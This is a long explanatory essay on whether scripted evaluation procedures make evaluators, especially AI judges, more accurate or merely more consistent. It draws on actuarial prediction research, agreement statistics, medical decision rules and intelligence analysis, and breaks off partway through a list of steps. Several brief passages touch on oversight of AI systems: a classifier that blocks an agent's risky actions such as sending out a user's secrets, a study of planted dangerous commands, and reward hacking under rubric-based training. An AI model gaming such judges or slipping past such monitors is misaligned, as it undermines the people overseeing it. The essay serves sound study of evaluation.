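# Do prescribed reasoning procedures make AI evaluators more accurate, or only more alike?

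## What scripted evaluation is, and why agreement is not accuracy

Scripted evaluation means judging something by a procedure written down beforehand. A teacher who marks essays against a points scheme does this, and so does a parole officer who fills in a risk table. Psychologists began arguing in the 1950s over whether such procedures improve human judgment, and intelligence services later took up the question. It now matters for AI too, because AI systems grade one another. People give a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) another model's answer and a list of things to check, then treat its verdict much as they would once have treated a person's.

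An *AI judge* is a language model that scores, compares or checks the output of an AI system. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) traces the use of AI judges to two evaluation projects of 2023 and describes it as the dominant way to evaluate language models today. An AI judge is also an *AI overseer* when people use its verdicts to train, approve or restrict another AI system.

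Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, are the most familiar use of scripted evaluation. For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations, according to a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. An AI judge then decides whether a given answer meets the criteria. Others can reuse the criteria and the judge to grade far more answers than any panel of doctors could. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 giving all 41,180 verdicts.

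Scripted evaluation is also used to train models. In mathematics or programming, a simple program can often check whether a model's answer is right, and training can reward the model accordingly. Medicine and most writing have no such check. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in these areas, an AI judge goes through a list of criteria and its verdicts become the reward, the number that training pushes the model to raise.

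AI overseers also monitor systems as they work. Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, and it can run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that reviews each action before the agent takes it and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. The classifier uses judgment, but part of its review is scripted. Anthropic designed it never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination.

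### What a procedure can fix

From here on, a *procedure* is anything fixed in advance about how an evaluator reaches a verdict. It can fix the *criteria* the evaluator must check, the *reasoning steps* the evaluator must follow, in order, before deciding, or the *combination rule*, the formula that turns separate findings into one score or decision. A *rubric* is a set of criteria with score levels or weights attached. Some rubrics use a graded score for each of several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. Others, such as HealthBench's, break quality down into small yes-or-no statements.

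Engineers already treat these parts as separate components. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) formally defines a rubric system with separate symbols for the criteria, the evaluator that applies them and the rule that aggregates the results. The definition leaves open how the evaluator thinks while applying a criterion, as do many real systems. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that fixes the criteria, the judging procedure and the aggregation rule. The system turns a human rubric into one checklist and reuses it unchanged for every text. The judge must mark each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cite evidence from the text, which the system checks. A formula fitted to 200 human-scored examples then converts the marks into a final score. Because the parts are separate,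 the team could measure the loss from removing each one.

The research on people covers these parts unevenly. Statistical prediction, also called mechanical or actuarial prediction, mainly fixes the combination rule: a formula turns facts such as a prisoner's age and number of earlier arrests into a risk score. The structured analytic techniques of intelligence agencies mainly fix the reasoning steps. An analyst might have to list several rival explanations and review the evidence against each, but still reaches the conclusion by judgment. If formulas beat clinicians, that is evidence about how to combine facts, and it may not hold for prescribed reasoning. Nor would the case for formulas be weaker if prescribed reasoning did little for analysts.

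Evidence about actuarial formulas is even harder to apply to AI judges. A rubric score looks like an actuarial formula, but most inputs to a parole formula are facts in a file, while the inputs to a rubric score are a language model's verdicts. Those verdicts can be wrong even when they are added up correctly.

### One rubric score, worked through

A hypothetical rubric for answering a parent whose baby has a fever gives 5 points for explaining when to seek urgent care, 3 for asking the baby's age and 2 for advice on fluids, and subtracts 4 for suggesting aspirin. An AI judge finds that a response covers urgent care and fluids but doesn't ask the baby's age or mention aspirin.

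Mahmoud and colleagues turn such findings into a score by adding the weights of the desired criteria the response meets and the size of every penalty it avoids, then dividing by the sum of all the weights, ignoring their signs. Here the score is (5 + 2 + 4) / 14 = 0.79. If the response had also suggested aspirin, it would have lost the 4 points and scored 7/14 = 0.50.

Other scoring rules produce different scores from the same findings. HealthBench subtracts any penalties from the points earned, then divides by the total positive points available, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) shows in pseudocode. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes grouping the criteria and counting a group only when every criterion in it is satisfied. For the table, suppose urgent care and the baby's age form one group, and fluids and the aspirin penalty form the other.

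| Combination rule | Covers urgent care and fluids, no aspirin | The same, but suggests aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for avoided penalties, divided by all weights | 11/14 = 0.79 | 7/14 = 0.50 |
| Penalties subtracted, divided by positive points | 7/10 = 0.70 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| All-or-nothing groups | 6/14 = 0.43 | 0/14 = 0 |

The differences matter most at the edges. A blank reply avoids the penalty, so it earns 4/14 = 0.29 under the top rule and nothing under the other two. (The data that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on contained no penalties, so this quirk did not affect their results.)

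A fixed combination rule removes one source of disagreement, because evaluators who apply it to the same findings get the same score. They can still disagree about the findings. An evaluator who thinks the advice on urgent care is too vague to count gets 6/14 = 0.43 instead of 0.79. The rule also provides no evidence that urgent care should be worth 5 points and the baby's age 3. If those weights are wrong, evaluators with the same findings will all get the same wrong score.

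### Noise and bias

*Reliability* is how consistently a case gets the same verdict when it is evaluated again or by a different evaluator. *Validity* is how well a verdict measures what it is meant to measure. *Accuracy* is how often, or how closely, verdicts match a known outcome or a trusted reference label. Reliability can be high while validity and accuracy are poor, because evaluators can make the same errors.

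*Noise* is unwanted scatter between verdicts on the same case. *Bias* is error in one direction that remains after averaging the verdicts. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein picture teams of friends at a shooting arcade, with each team sharing one rifle. A biased team's shots miss in the same direction, so anyone could predict roughly where its next shot will land.

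The usual measure of total error is the mean squared error: take each verdict's distance from the truth, square it, and average. It splits exactly in two. Write each error as the average error *b* plus that verdict's own deviation *d*. Squaring gives *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². The deviations average to zero, so the middle term vanishes when one averages over all verdicts, and what is left is

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

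where noise is the standard deviation of the verdicts. Kahneman, a psychologist who spent most of his career on bias, called the equation "completely trivial" and yet extremely important in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*. He suspected that in many situations noise does more damage than bias.

To see how the equation applies to scripts, suppose an answer deserves 70 points out of 100, and two evaluators working freely give it 68 and 80. Their average is 74, so the bias is 4, and each score is 6 points from that average, so the noise is 6. The mean squared error is 16 + 36 = 52. Now suppose a script halves the noise.

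| | Scores given | Gap between evaluators | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No script | 68 and 80 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 52 |
| Script that leaves bias alone | 71 and 77 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 25 |
| Script that raises bias | 74 and 80 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 58 |

If the script leaves the bias at 4, the error falls by more than half. If it raises the bias to 7, the evaluators agree just as closely but are less accurate than they were without a script. The break-even point is a bias of about 6.6. The gap shrinks from 12 to 6 in both cases, so someone who doesn't know that the right score was 70 can't tell which of the two scripts they have.

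AI judges show both kinds of error. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found noise even within a single judge. When two small OpenAI models each scored the same answers repeatedly, 44.7% of the variance in scores came from the repetition alone. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents a bias that came from the script. The study was meant to count falsehoods that AI agents asserted, but its judge was instructed to flag any statement incompatible with the facts, so it also flagged agents that were only reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges, scored the same way, reproduced the result. Because the fault was in the instructions, a better judge would not have helped, nor would averaging the three, which reduces noise but not bias.

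Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define validity as a test with two parts. A valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and must change it when an edit alters that quality. They argue that most research on AI judges checks only the first part, which a judge could pass perfectly by returning the same verdict for everything. They also prove that a judge's score on one part places no limit on its score on the other. The judges they tested were much better at keeping a verdict when they should than at changing it when an edit required it.

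### Agreement beyond chance

Evaluators agree on some cases by luck, and the standard statistics of agreement subtract the luck. For two evaluators who sort cases into categories the usual one is *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two AI judges mark 100 responses as pass or fail, and each passes 80 of them. They agree on 84, with both passing 72 and both failing 12. If each had picked its 80 passes at random, they would be expected to agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the responses. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50, which means that 84% agreement is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

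*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of evaluators and with ordered scales, where a 7 against an 8 should count as less disagreement than a 2 against an 8. For the two judges above, alpha is also 0.50.

Both figures depend on the cases as well as the evaluators. If each judge had passed 50 of the 100 responses, chance agreement would be 0.50, and the same 84 matches would give a kappa of 0.68. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives a more extreme example using KR-20, an older reliability coefficient from exam research. An AI judge's coefficient was 0.52, but a scorer that made no mistakes would also have got 0.52 on the same responses, because the choice of responses largely determined the value.

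Chance correction accounts for agreement due to luck, but not for agreement due to shared mistakes. In the example with 84 agreements and 16 disagreements, exactly one judge is right each time they disagree on a pass-or-fail question, so their average accuracy on those 16 is 50%. If all 84 shared verdicts are correct, their average accuracy overall is 92%. If all 84 are wrong, it is 8%. Kappa is 0.50 in both cases. Disagreement therefore limits how accurate the judges can be on average, which is a reason to want less of it, but agreement does not guarantee accuracy. Nor does a judge's agreement with itself. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always preferred whichever answer came first would be perfectly repeatable.

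When kappa is calculated between a judge and a set of labels taken as correct, the formula is the same, but the result measures accuracy, provided the labels can be trusted.

### What to check a verdict against

Measuring accuracy requires a reference, and the best reference is an outcome, such as whether a released prisoner commits another crime. Much of the research on statistical prediction relies on such outcomes. But they arrive late, and often only for the cases someone acted on. If a parole board refuses to release a prisoner, no one can observe whether that prisoner would have reoffended. Outcomes are scarce for AI judges because hardly anyone follows up on cases, for example to learn whether a parent who read a chatbot's advice took the baby to hospital in time.

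Accuracy can also be measured against checkable answers, such as a mathematical result or whether code passes its tests. Researchers can also plant a case whose answer they already know. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked with a programming agent, and researchers replaced one of the requests awaiting their approval with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while a classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. These figures don't show how often the classifier blocks harmless commands, and a planted danger may be easier to spot than a real one. A broader limitation is that checkable answers exist mostly for tasks where an AI judge is least needed.

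For everything else, researchers fall back on human labels, which are also noisy. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians graded the same 911 items, and their agreement had a kappa of only 0.51. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared an AI judge with physicians on 29,511 HealthBench judgments, using a measure that balances performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts. The judge scored 0.698 against the physicians, compared with 0.672 for the physicians against one another.

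An AI judge can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other without being more accurate than they are. Suppose each physician is right on 85% of yes-or-no items, with independent mistakes. Two physicians will then agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. A judge that is never wrong will match either of them 85% of the time, more often than they match each other, but will still appear to err on 15% of items. A judge that has picked up the physicians' own mistakes can match them more than 85% of the time, and will then look better than the perfect one. Having the physicians settle their differences, as in *JHealthBench-L*, reduces the noise in the labels but cannot catch a mistake that both physicians made.

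A judge can also match the labels for the wrong reasons. Chen, Chen and colleagues built a predictor that saw only surface features of the texts, not their meaning. It reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, one of the most widely used. In RewardBench, another popular dataset, its makers tried to stop longer answers from winning by default, but they overcorrected. The shorter answer is now labeled correct in 59.7% of pairs, so a judge can score above chance by always choosing it.

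Some studies replace human labels with the verdicts of stronger AI judges. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three leading models, which they call a stronger reference, not the truth. Scores against such a panel still measure agreement, even if a table labels them "accuracy".

Some questions may also have no right answer. A Prospect magazine review of Kahneman's book on noise objected that criminal sentences have no true value, so the error equation cannot apply to them, however unfairly they may vary. The same objection applies to AI judges that rate an essay's style. It is much weaker where someone could in principle observe the consequences of a wrong verdict, as with medical advice or a dangerous command. In those cases, whether a procedure makes verdicts more accurate is a question of fact.

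### Three positions

Some argue that fixed rules make verdicts more accurate than free judgment does, because evaluators left to themselves apply their own standards unevenly. Opponents answer that procedures mostly produce agreement, because evaluators all follow the script, including its mistakes, and stop looking for what it omits. A third group would structure only part of the judgment. Evaluators would first use fixed criteria to make separate findings, then form an overall verdict freely.

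## The case that fixed rules beat expert judgment

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a simple way to predict which Illinois prisoners would break parole. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his offense and whether he had ever held a job. He scored each fact 1 if it counted in the man's favor and 0 if it didn't, then added up the scores. Only one of the 68 men who scored 16 or more committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 who scored below five.

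*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports how Burgess's sums compared with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. When predicting that a man would keep parole, the psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time, and the sums 86%. When predicting a violation, the psychiatrists were right 30% and 51% of the time, and the sums 51%. Neither psychiatrist matched the sums on both kinds of prediction, even though both could answer "uncertain" and Burgess's method could not.

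Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, turned such results into a general argument in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He concluded that when an expert and a formula have the same information, and the question has only a few possible answers, the formula will predict at least as well as the expert. The information could include human impressions. For example, an interviewer could rate how hostile a patient seemed, and the formula could use that rating. Meehl objected only to the way experts combine information, and he still thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions.

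Clinicians objected that they could tell when a case was an exception. Meehl replied that someone should count how often they were right when they said so, and ignore their judgment in those cases if the table of past cases was more accurate.

In a 1989 article in *Science*, Meehl and the psychologists Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued that a fair comparison must give the expert and the formula the same data and test the formula on new cases, because any formula looks too accurate on the cases used to build it. They attributed the experts' lower accuracy partly to inconsistency. Fatigue or a memorable recent patient may lead a clinician to judge the same file differently from one day to the next.

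### Why a formula can beat the expert it copies

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) argues that people, especially experts, are good at knowing what information to look for but bad at combining it. One of its examples is a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom eventually died. Doctors recorded several features of each patient's biopsy, then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but the features they had recorded did predict survival when a statistician combined them in a formula.

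The weights in that formula came from data on the patients' survival. But a formula can improve on an expert even without outcome data, by copying the expert. Dawes calls this *bootstrapping*. Someone collects an expert's past judgments, finds the weighted sum of the inputs that best reproduces them, and uses that sum in place of the expert.

In a made-up example, an admissions officer rates six applicants from their grades and a test score, each out of 10. Grades and the test matter equally, and each applicant's later result is five times the sum of the two. The officer gives grades more weight than the test and also rates identical files differently.

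| Grades | Test | Officer's rating | Formula copied from the officer | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| 8 | 8 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| 8 | 4 | 74 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 4 | 54 | 64 | 60 |
| 4 | 8 | 66 | 56 | 60 |
| 4 | 8 | 46 | 56 | 60 |

The weighted sum that best fits the officer's ratings is 6 × grades + 4 × test. It keeps the officer's lean toward grades, so it is still off by 4 points on the uneven applicants. But it gives identical files identical ratings. The officer's mean squared error is about 111 and the formula's is about 11. The difference of 100 is the square of the 10-point scatter in the officer's ratings. The officer also ranked the second applicant below the third, a mistake the formula doesn't make.

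This works only because the officer's inconsistencies didn't reflect real differences between the applicants. If the officer had marked down the second applicant for a real weakness that didn't show up in the grades or the test, the formula would have lost that information.

Dawes reports five data sets in which he and a colleague compared judges with models built to imitate them. The figures are correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

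| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formulas copied from judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
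| Values assigned to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not reported |

The copies beat the judges every time. Dawes and his colleague also tested formulas in which they set only the direction of each weight, so that better grades always counted in a student's favor, and chose its size at random. These formulas did about as well as the copies, which makes it doubtful that the copies beat the judges because the judges had a sound policy and applied it unevenly. The judges evidently knew whether each fact counted for or against a student, but their sense of how much each one mattered added little.

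### Equal weights

If random weights work, the obvious choice is to make all the weights equal. Dawes calls a formula *proper* when someone has chosen its weights to fit known outcomes as closely as possible, and *improper* otherwise. Equal weights are improper, and they beat the judges in all five rows of the table. In three of the four rows that allow a comparison, they also beat fitted weights on new cases.

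The inputs need a common scale before they can be added. Dawes asks how to compare an applicant who has 750 on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a standard entrance test, and a grade average of 3.3 with another who has 680 and 3.7. He notes that serious applicants range from 500 to 800 on the test and from 3.0 to 4.0 in grades. Dawes standardizes statistically, but rescaling each range to run from 0 to 1 illustrates the idea. The first applicant then gets 0.83 + 0.30 = 1.13 and the second gets 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30, so the second is ahead.

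Doubling the weight of the test would put the first applicant ahead, 1.97 to 1.90. Weights can therefore decide between two close applicants, but they matter much less over a whole pool. If one committee scores people by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y, where X and Y are unrelated inputs on the same scale, their scores still correlate at .80. Dawes calls this a flat maximum, meaning that weights anywhere near the best ones give nearly the best results.

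Weights fitted to past cases pick up chance patterns in those cases. Dawes estimated that they need 15 or 20 past cases per input to outperform equal weights on new cases, and few committees have that many.

Dawes enjoyed showing that even a crude formula could predict well. When a physician asked him to predict how well the physician and his wife got along, Dawes thought of subtracting how often a couple argued from how often they made love. In a colleague's data on 42 couples, only two of the 30 happy couples argued more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did.

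Dawes knew of one published failure of bootstrapping. Forty-three bank loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judged which would go bankrupt. They were right 74% of the time on average, while formulas modeled on their judgments were right 72% of the time. Another psychologist reanalyzed the data after correcting for highly skewed ratios, and found that 72% of the formulas were more accurate than the officers they modeled. Dawes added that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

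### How far the scoring decides the winner

Recht accepts Meehl's findings but thinks that the rules of the contest nearly guarantee them. His argument is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files and 30 of them will reoffend. A forecaster gives each man a probability *p* of reoffending and pays a penalty equal to the squared distance between *p* and what happens, counted as 1 or 0. If a share *q* of the men reoffend, the average penalty for giving everyone the same *p* is

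q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second term. The first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, the actual reoffending rate for men with that file. Giving everyone 0.30 results in an average penalty of 0.21. An expert might instead give half the men 0.1 and the other half 0.5. If both halves actually reoffend at a rate of 0.30, the average penalty rises to 0.25. But if the halves reoffend at rates of 0.1 and 0.5, as the expert predicted, it falls to 0.17.

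So a formula is guaranteed to beat only someone who treats identical files differently for no good reason, and only if past rates still hold. It may lose to someone who knows more than is in the file. Recht warns that past rates often don't hold, because populations change. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, while some medical risk scores stay the same for decades.

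The dispute is therefore about whether experts' departures from a formula contain information about the outcome. To measure this, psychologists fit one formula to the expert's judgments and another to the outcomes, then check whether the variation in the judgments that the first formula leaves unexplained correlates with the variation in the outcomes that the second leaves unexplained. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) cites a 2008 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) that found this correlation was typically zero or very small. Experts do notice real exceptions, such as a broken leg that will keep a regular moviegoer at home, but on the tasks researchers have studied, the exceptions experts think they see have added little to accuracy.

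Recht objects more fundamentally to scoring by averages at all. A parole officer or a family doctor may help someone in ways the outcome data don't record, and that person has little reason to care about the average. Dawes would probably have answered with his own experience of a hospital in Ann Arbor, which stopped using a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because the formula made obvious errors. As far as he knew, nobody had ever found a clinician who made fewer errors overall.

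### What the pooled studies found

In the best-known review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues collected 136 English-language studies of human health and behavior that reported at least one prediction by human judgment and one by a mechanical method. They defined a mechanical method as anything that always returns the same answer for the same inputs, including fitted formulas, simple sums, actuarial tables and computer programs.

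Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than clinicians' judgment on average, but it did not clearly win in most studies. If a clear win requires a gap of roughly nine or ten percentage points in the share of correct predictions, the formulas won in 46% of studies, tied in 48% and lost in 6%. Other versions of the analysis put the formulas' clear wins at 33% to 47% of studies and the clinicians' at 6% to 16%.

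Formulas kept their lead regardless of the task or the judges' profession or experience, and clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included clinical interviews. Six years later, another team tallied 48 comparisons from an overlapping literature. Recht reports that 52% favored statistics, 38% were about even and 10% favored clinicians.

On these figures, an organization that replaced an expert's overall judgment with a formula would have about an even chance of doing clearly better and a small chance of doing clearly worse. Since a formula is usually much cheaper to run than an expert, there is reason to prefer it even when the two perform about equally well.

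Kuncel and colleagues did the same for hiring and university admissions, using 25 samples from 17 studies to compare how well formulas and experts predicted later performance from tests, interviews and records. In the middle column below, the formula uses weights established from a large body of data. In the last column, it uses weights from one sample to make predictions about new applicants, which is a harder test.

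| Outcome | Experts | Formula, well-established weights | Formula, weights from one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .28 | .44 | .40 |
| Advancement at work | .36 | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .16 | .31 | .31 |
| Grade average | .48 | .58 | .56 |
| Other academic success | .46 | .47 | .46 |

The formulas' advantage for job performance is large on both tests, at 57% or 43% depending on the column. For advancement and for academic success other than grades, the advantage disappears on the harder test. The training figures come from only two samples and 188 people. The experts did not outperform the formulas in any row.

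Employers have taken little notice. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) observe that practitioners and policymakers seldom combine information mechanically, however robust the research.

The newest large meta-analysis, by Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), returns to Burgess's subject. They pooled 31 studies with 45,673 judgments of how likely people were to reoffend. Viljoen had earlier pointed out that many people believed risk assessment tools were more accurate than unaided judgment, although the quality of the evidence was unclear. In the pooled studies, total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgments did. The result held after the team accounted for flaws in the studies and for differences in population and setting.

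Prediction tools can be more accurate than unaided judgment and still often be wrong. Palo Alto University's overview of recent meta-analyses on risk assessment tools cites pooled figures showing that 41% of people whom violence prediction tools classed as high risk went on to commit a violent offense, while 91% of those classed as low risk did not. The overview also reports that purely actuarial tools were no more accurate than tools that guide a professional to a final judgment. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making everyone consider the same list of facts, rather than from the formula itself.

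### Did the experts get a fair fight?

Kuncel and colleagues excluded any comparison in which the formula used information that the expert lacked, and in many of their samples the expert had more information than the formula. They acknowledge one partial exception, where the two figures came from separate meta-analyses. This is evidence against critics' long-held suspicion that the studies handicapped the experts, most obviously by giving them only what could be typed into a formula. The poor results with interviews also suggest that extra information can make a judge worse. An interviewer who has been charmed by a candidate may give too little weight to the test scores.

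The complaint that researchers picked weak experts is more convincing. In two of Dawes's five data sets, the judges were graduate students guessing the grades of other graduate students. In a third, the admissions committee's correlation of .19 is based on only 23 people, because the committee kept changing its rating scale. The committee had also already used its ratings to reject the weakest applicants, so the ratings of those it admitted fell in a narrow range, which made them less likely to correlate with anything. This selection also lowered the formula's correlation, but probably by less.

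Dawes often heard the complaint, once from a university vice-president, that his research proved only that he had used poor judges. He replied that his critics had had 25 years to produce better ones and hadn't. Even when the judges were professionals, few did well. Of 29 clinical psychologists who tried to tell neurosis from psychosis, five beat the equal-weight formula and none beat the fitted one.

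### Medical diagnosis

The critics' best evidence comes from medicine. In *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment*, Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015) reviewed rules that help doctors decide whether a patient has a condition such as a blood clot in the lung. They found 31 studies in which a rule and a doctor had assessed the same patients, with 46 comparisons across 13 conditions. For each comparison, they looked at how many patients the rule and the doctor each cleared, and how many of those patients turned out to have the disease.

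The rules missed significantly fewer cases than expert judgment in only two of the 46 comparisons, and they raised more false alarms in both. In 36 comparisons, the rules and the experts missed similar numbers of cases, and the rules raised fewer false alarms in nine of those. The rules missed more cases in the other eight.

Many of these differences are differences in caution. In one study of 8,138 emergency patients, doctors ruled out a lung clot in 67%, and 3.0% of those patients had one. A rule that cleared only patients with no warning signs ruled out a clot in 24%, and 1.3% of those patients had one. The rule was safer but sent far more people for tests. Neither was plainly more accurate, and a hospital would have to decide how many extra scans it would accept to avoid one missed clot. A single measure of accuracy, like those in most of the psychology studies, can hide this trade-off.

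In other comparisons, the doctors did better. Among 405 patients with a suspected clot in the leg, doctors cleared 58% and a scoring rule cleared 56%. Of the patients the doctors cleared, 19% had a clot, compared with 32% of those the rule cleared.

Three features of the review help explain why its results differ from those in psychology. The doctors had examined the patients in person and could use anything they noticed. The rules were tested on patients from a different time or place than those used to develop them, which is harder than a test on new cases from the same clinic. And in 33 of the 46 comparisons, the doctors filled in a structured form before giving their opinion. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the form itself may have made the doctors more accurate. If so, these studies compared rules with doctors who were already following part of a procedure, and that part was often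 enough to match the rules.

Defenders of rules can fairly say that "similar" here means only that a statistical test found no difference, and that some of the studies were tiny, including one with 18 patients. They can also point to a large randomized trial of the Ottawa ankle rules, which tell doctors who needs an X-ray. In the trial, 79% of patients got an X-ray when staff applied the rules, compared with 99.6% when emergency physicians decided. By contrast, in two of the three ankle studies in the review, the rules looked much less efficient than doctors. This may be because doctors feel freer to say an X-ray isn't needed when they know every patient in the study will get one anyway.

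The studies have other weaknesses that make the rules' record less convincing. Researchers often calculated a rule's result afterward, perhaps already knowing the diagnosis, which would tend to make the rule look more accurate than it was. Meehl's claim that a formula will do at least as well as the expert does not seem safe to apply to doctors who have examined the patient and worked through a good form.

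### What the evidence covers

Fixed rules for combining facts have their strongest record when people can record the relevant facts as numbers or categories, the outcome later becomes known, and new cases resemble old ones. Under those conditions, the rules usually match an expert and often do better.

Dawes wanted to use fixed rules even where the outcome can't be measured in time to be useful. He argued that admissions committees, for example, care about something like a student's fulfillment over a whole career. They can't measure that when they choose students, but they know that students with more ability and past achievement tend to do better, so they should standardize measures of both and add them up. This is a reasonable bet, but it relies on an analogy with cases where outcomes were available.

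His example is a dispute over police bullets in Denver. In the 1970s the city's police wanted a bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, and opponents feared worse injuries. Two researchers asked policymakers which qualities mattered, and they named stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each quality, and the researchers weighted the three equally because the policymakers couldn't agree on weights. The winning bullet scored better than the one in use on both stopping power and injury, and everyone accepted it, which ended a bitter argument. Whether it was the best bullet depended on the experts' ratings, which no one had checked against actual shootings.

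None of this research tests prescribed reasoning steps. The doctors' forms come closest, but they specified only what the doctors had to record, not how to reason about it.

### What the position predicts for AI judges

If Meehl and Dawes are right about evaluators in general, an AI judge should do better when it makes only the separate findings and a formula adds them up. The sum should track a trusted reference more closely than an overall score the judge gives freely from the same findings. The gain should be largest for erratic judges, like the small OpenAI models in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. Averaging several free verdicts should achieve part of the same gain. Kuncel and colleagues thought that averaging over several raters was the most promising way to improve human judgment without replacing it.

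Exact weights should matter little. A plain count of the criteria an answer meets should rank answers almost as well as points carefully assigned by physicians, provided that meeting each criterion makes an answer better. This prediction is weaker when criteria are negatively correlated, as thoroughness and brevity are. If X and Y in the earlier example had a correlation of −.5, the two committees' scores would correlate at .50 instead of .80.

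Fitting weights should take many examples. By Dawes's rule of thumb, the 200 human-scored texts that Hong and colleagues used are enough to fit 10 to 13 weights. The team fitted its formula to human scores rather than outcomes, so the formula is a bootstrapped model of the graders. It should remove much of the noise in their scores but keep their biases.

The case for fixed rules gives no reason to expect any benefit from telling a judge how to reason before it decides. Adding up the judge's findings by a fixed rule also shouldn't help much if those findings are poor. Dawes could trust the doctors' readings of biopsies because the features they recorded predicted survival, but someone would have to check an AI judge's findings on each criterion.

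## The case that procedures bring agreement without accuracy

Meehl and Dawes wanted formulas to combine the facts. Intelligence agencies seldom have a table of past cases to build a formula from, so they have instead tried to improve analysts' reasoning by training them in structured analytic techniques. People who doubt that procedures make judgment more accurate draw much of their evidence from these techniques.

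Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, devised some of the most influential techniques. He had worked on the case of Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet defector whom American intelligence suspected of being a planted agent, and concluded that his colleagues had not tried hard enough to find other explanations for the suspicious facts. Analysts were free to use or ignore such techniques until the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003 exposed serious intelligence failures. A 2004 law then made the techniques mandatory in the United States, and Britain and other countries made similar reforms.

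Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that the techniques spread because influential people endorsed them and no agency wanted to fall behind, though nobody had shown that they worked. In 2010, when members of an online forum suggested testing Heuer's best-known technique, he asked whether a "common sense judgment" in its favor wasn't enough. He added that he would be inclined to ignore any test that didn't copy exactly how agencies used it.

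### How Analysis of Competing Hypotheses works

That technique is *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, or ACH. Heuer designed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a favored explanation and discount the rest. The analyst goes through eight steps:

1. List every plausible hypothesis.
2. List the relevant evidence, including anything conspicuously missing.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rate how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis.
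4. Remove evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, since it can't help to decide between them.
5. Add up the evidence *against* each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least against it is the most likely.
6. Check whether the result depends on a few pieces of evidence that could be wrong.
7. Report how likely each hypothesis is compared with the others.
8. Name future events that would suggest the conclusion is mistaken.

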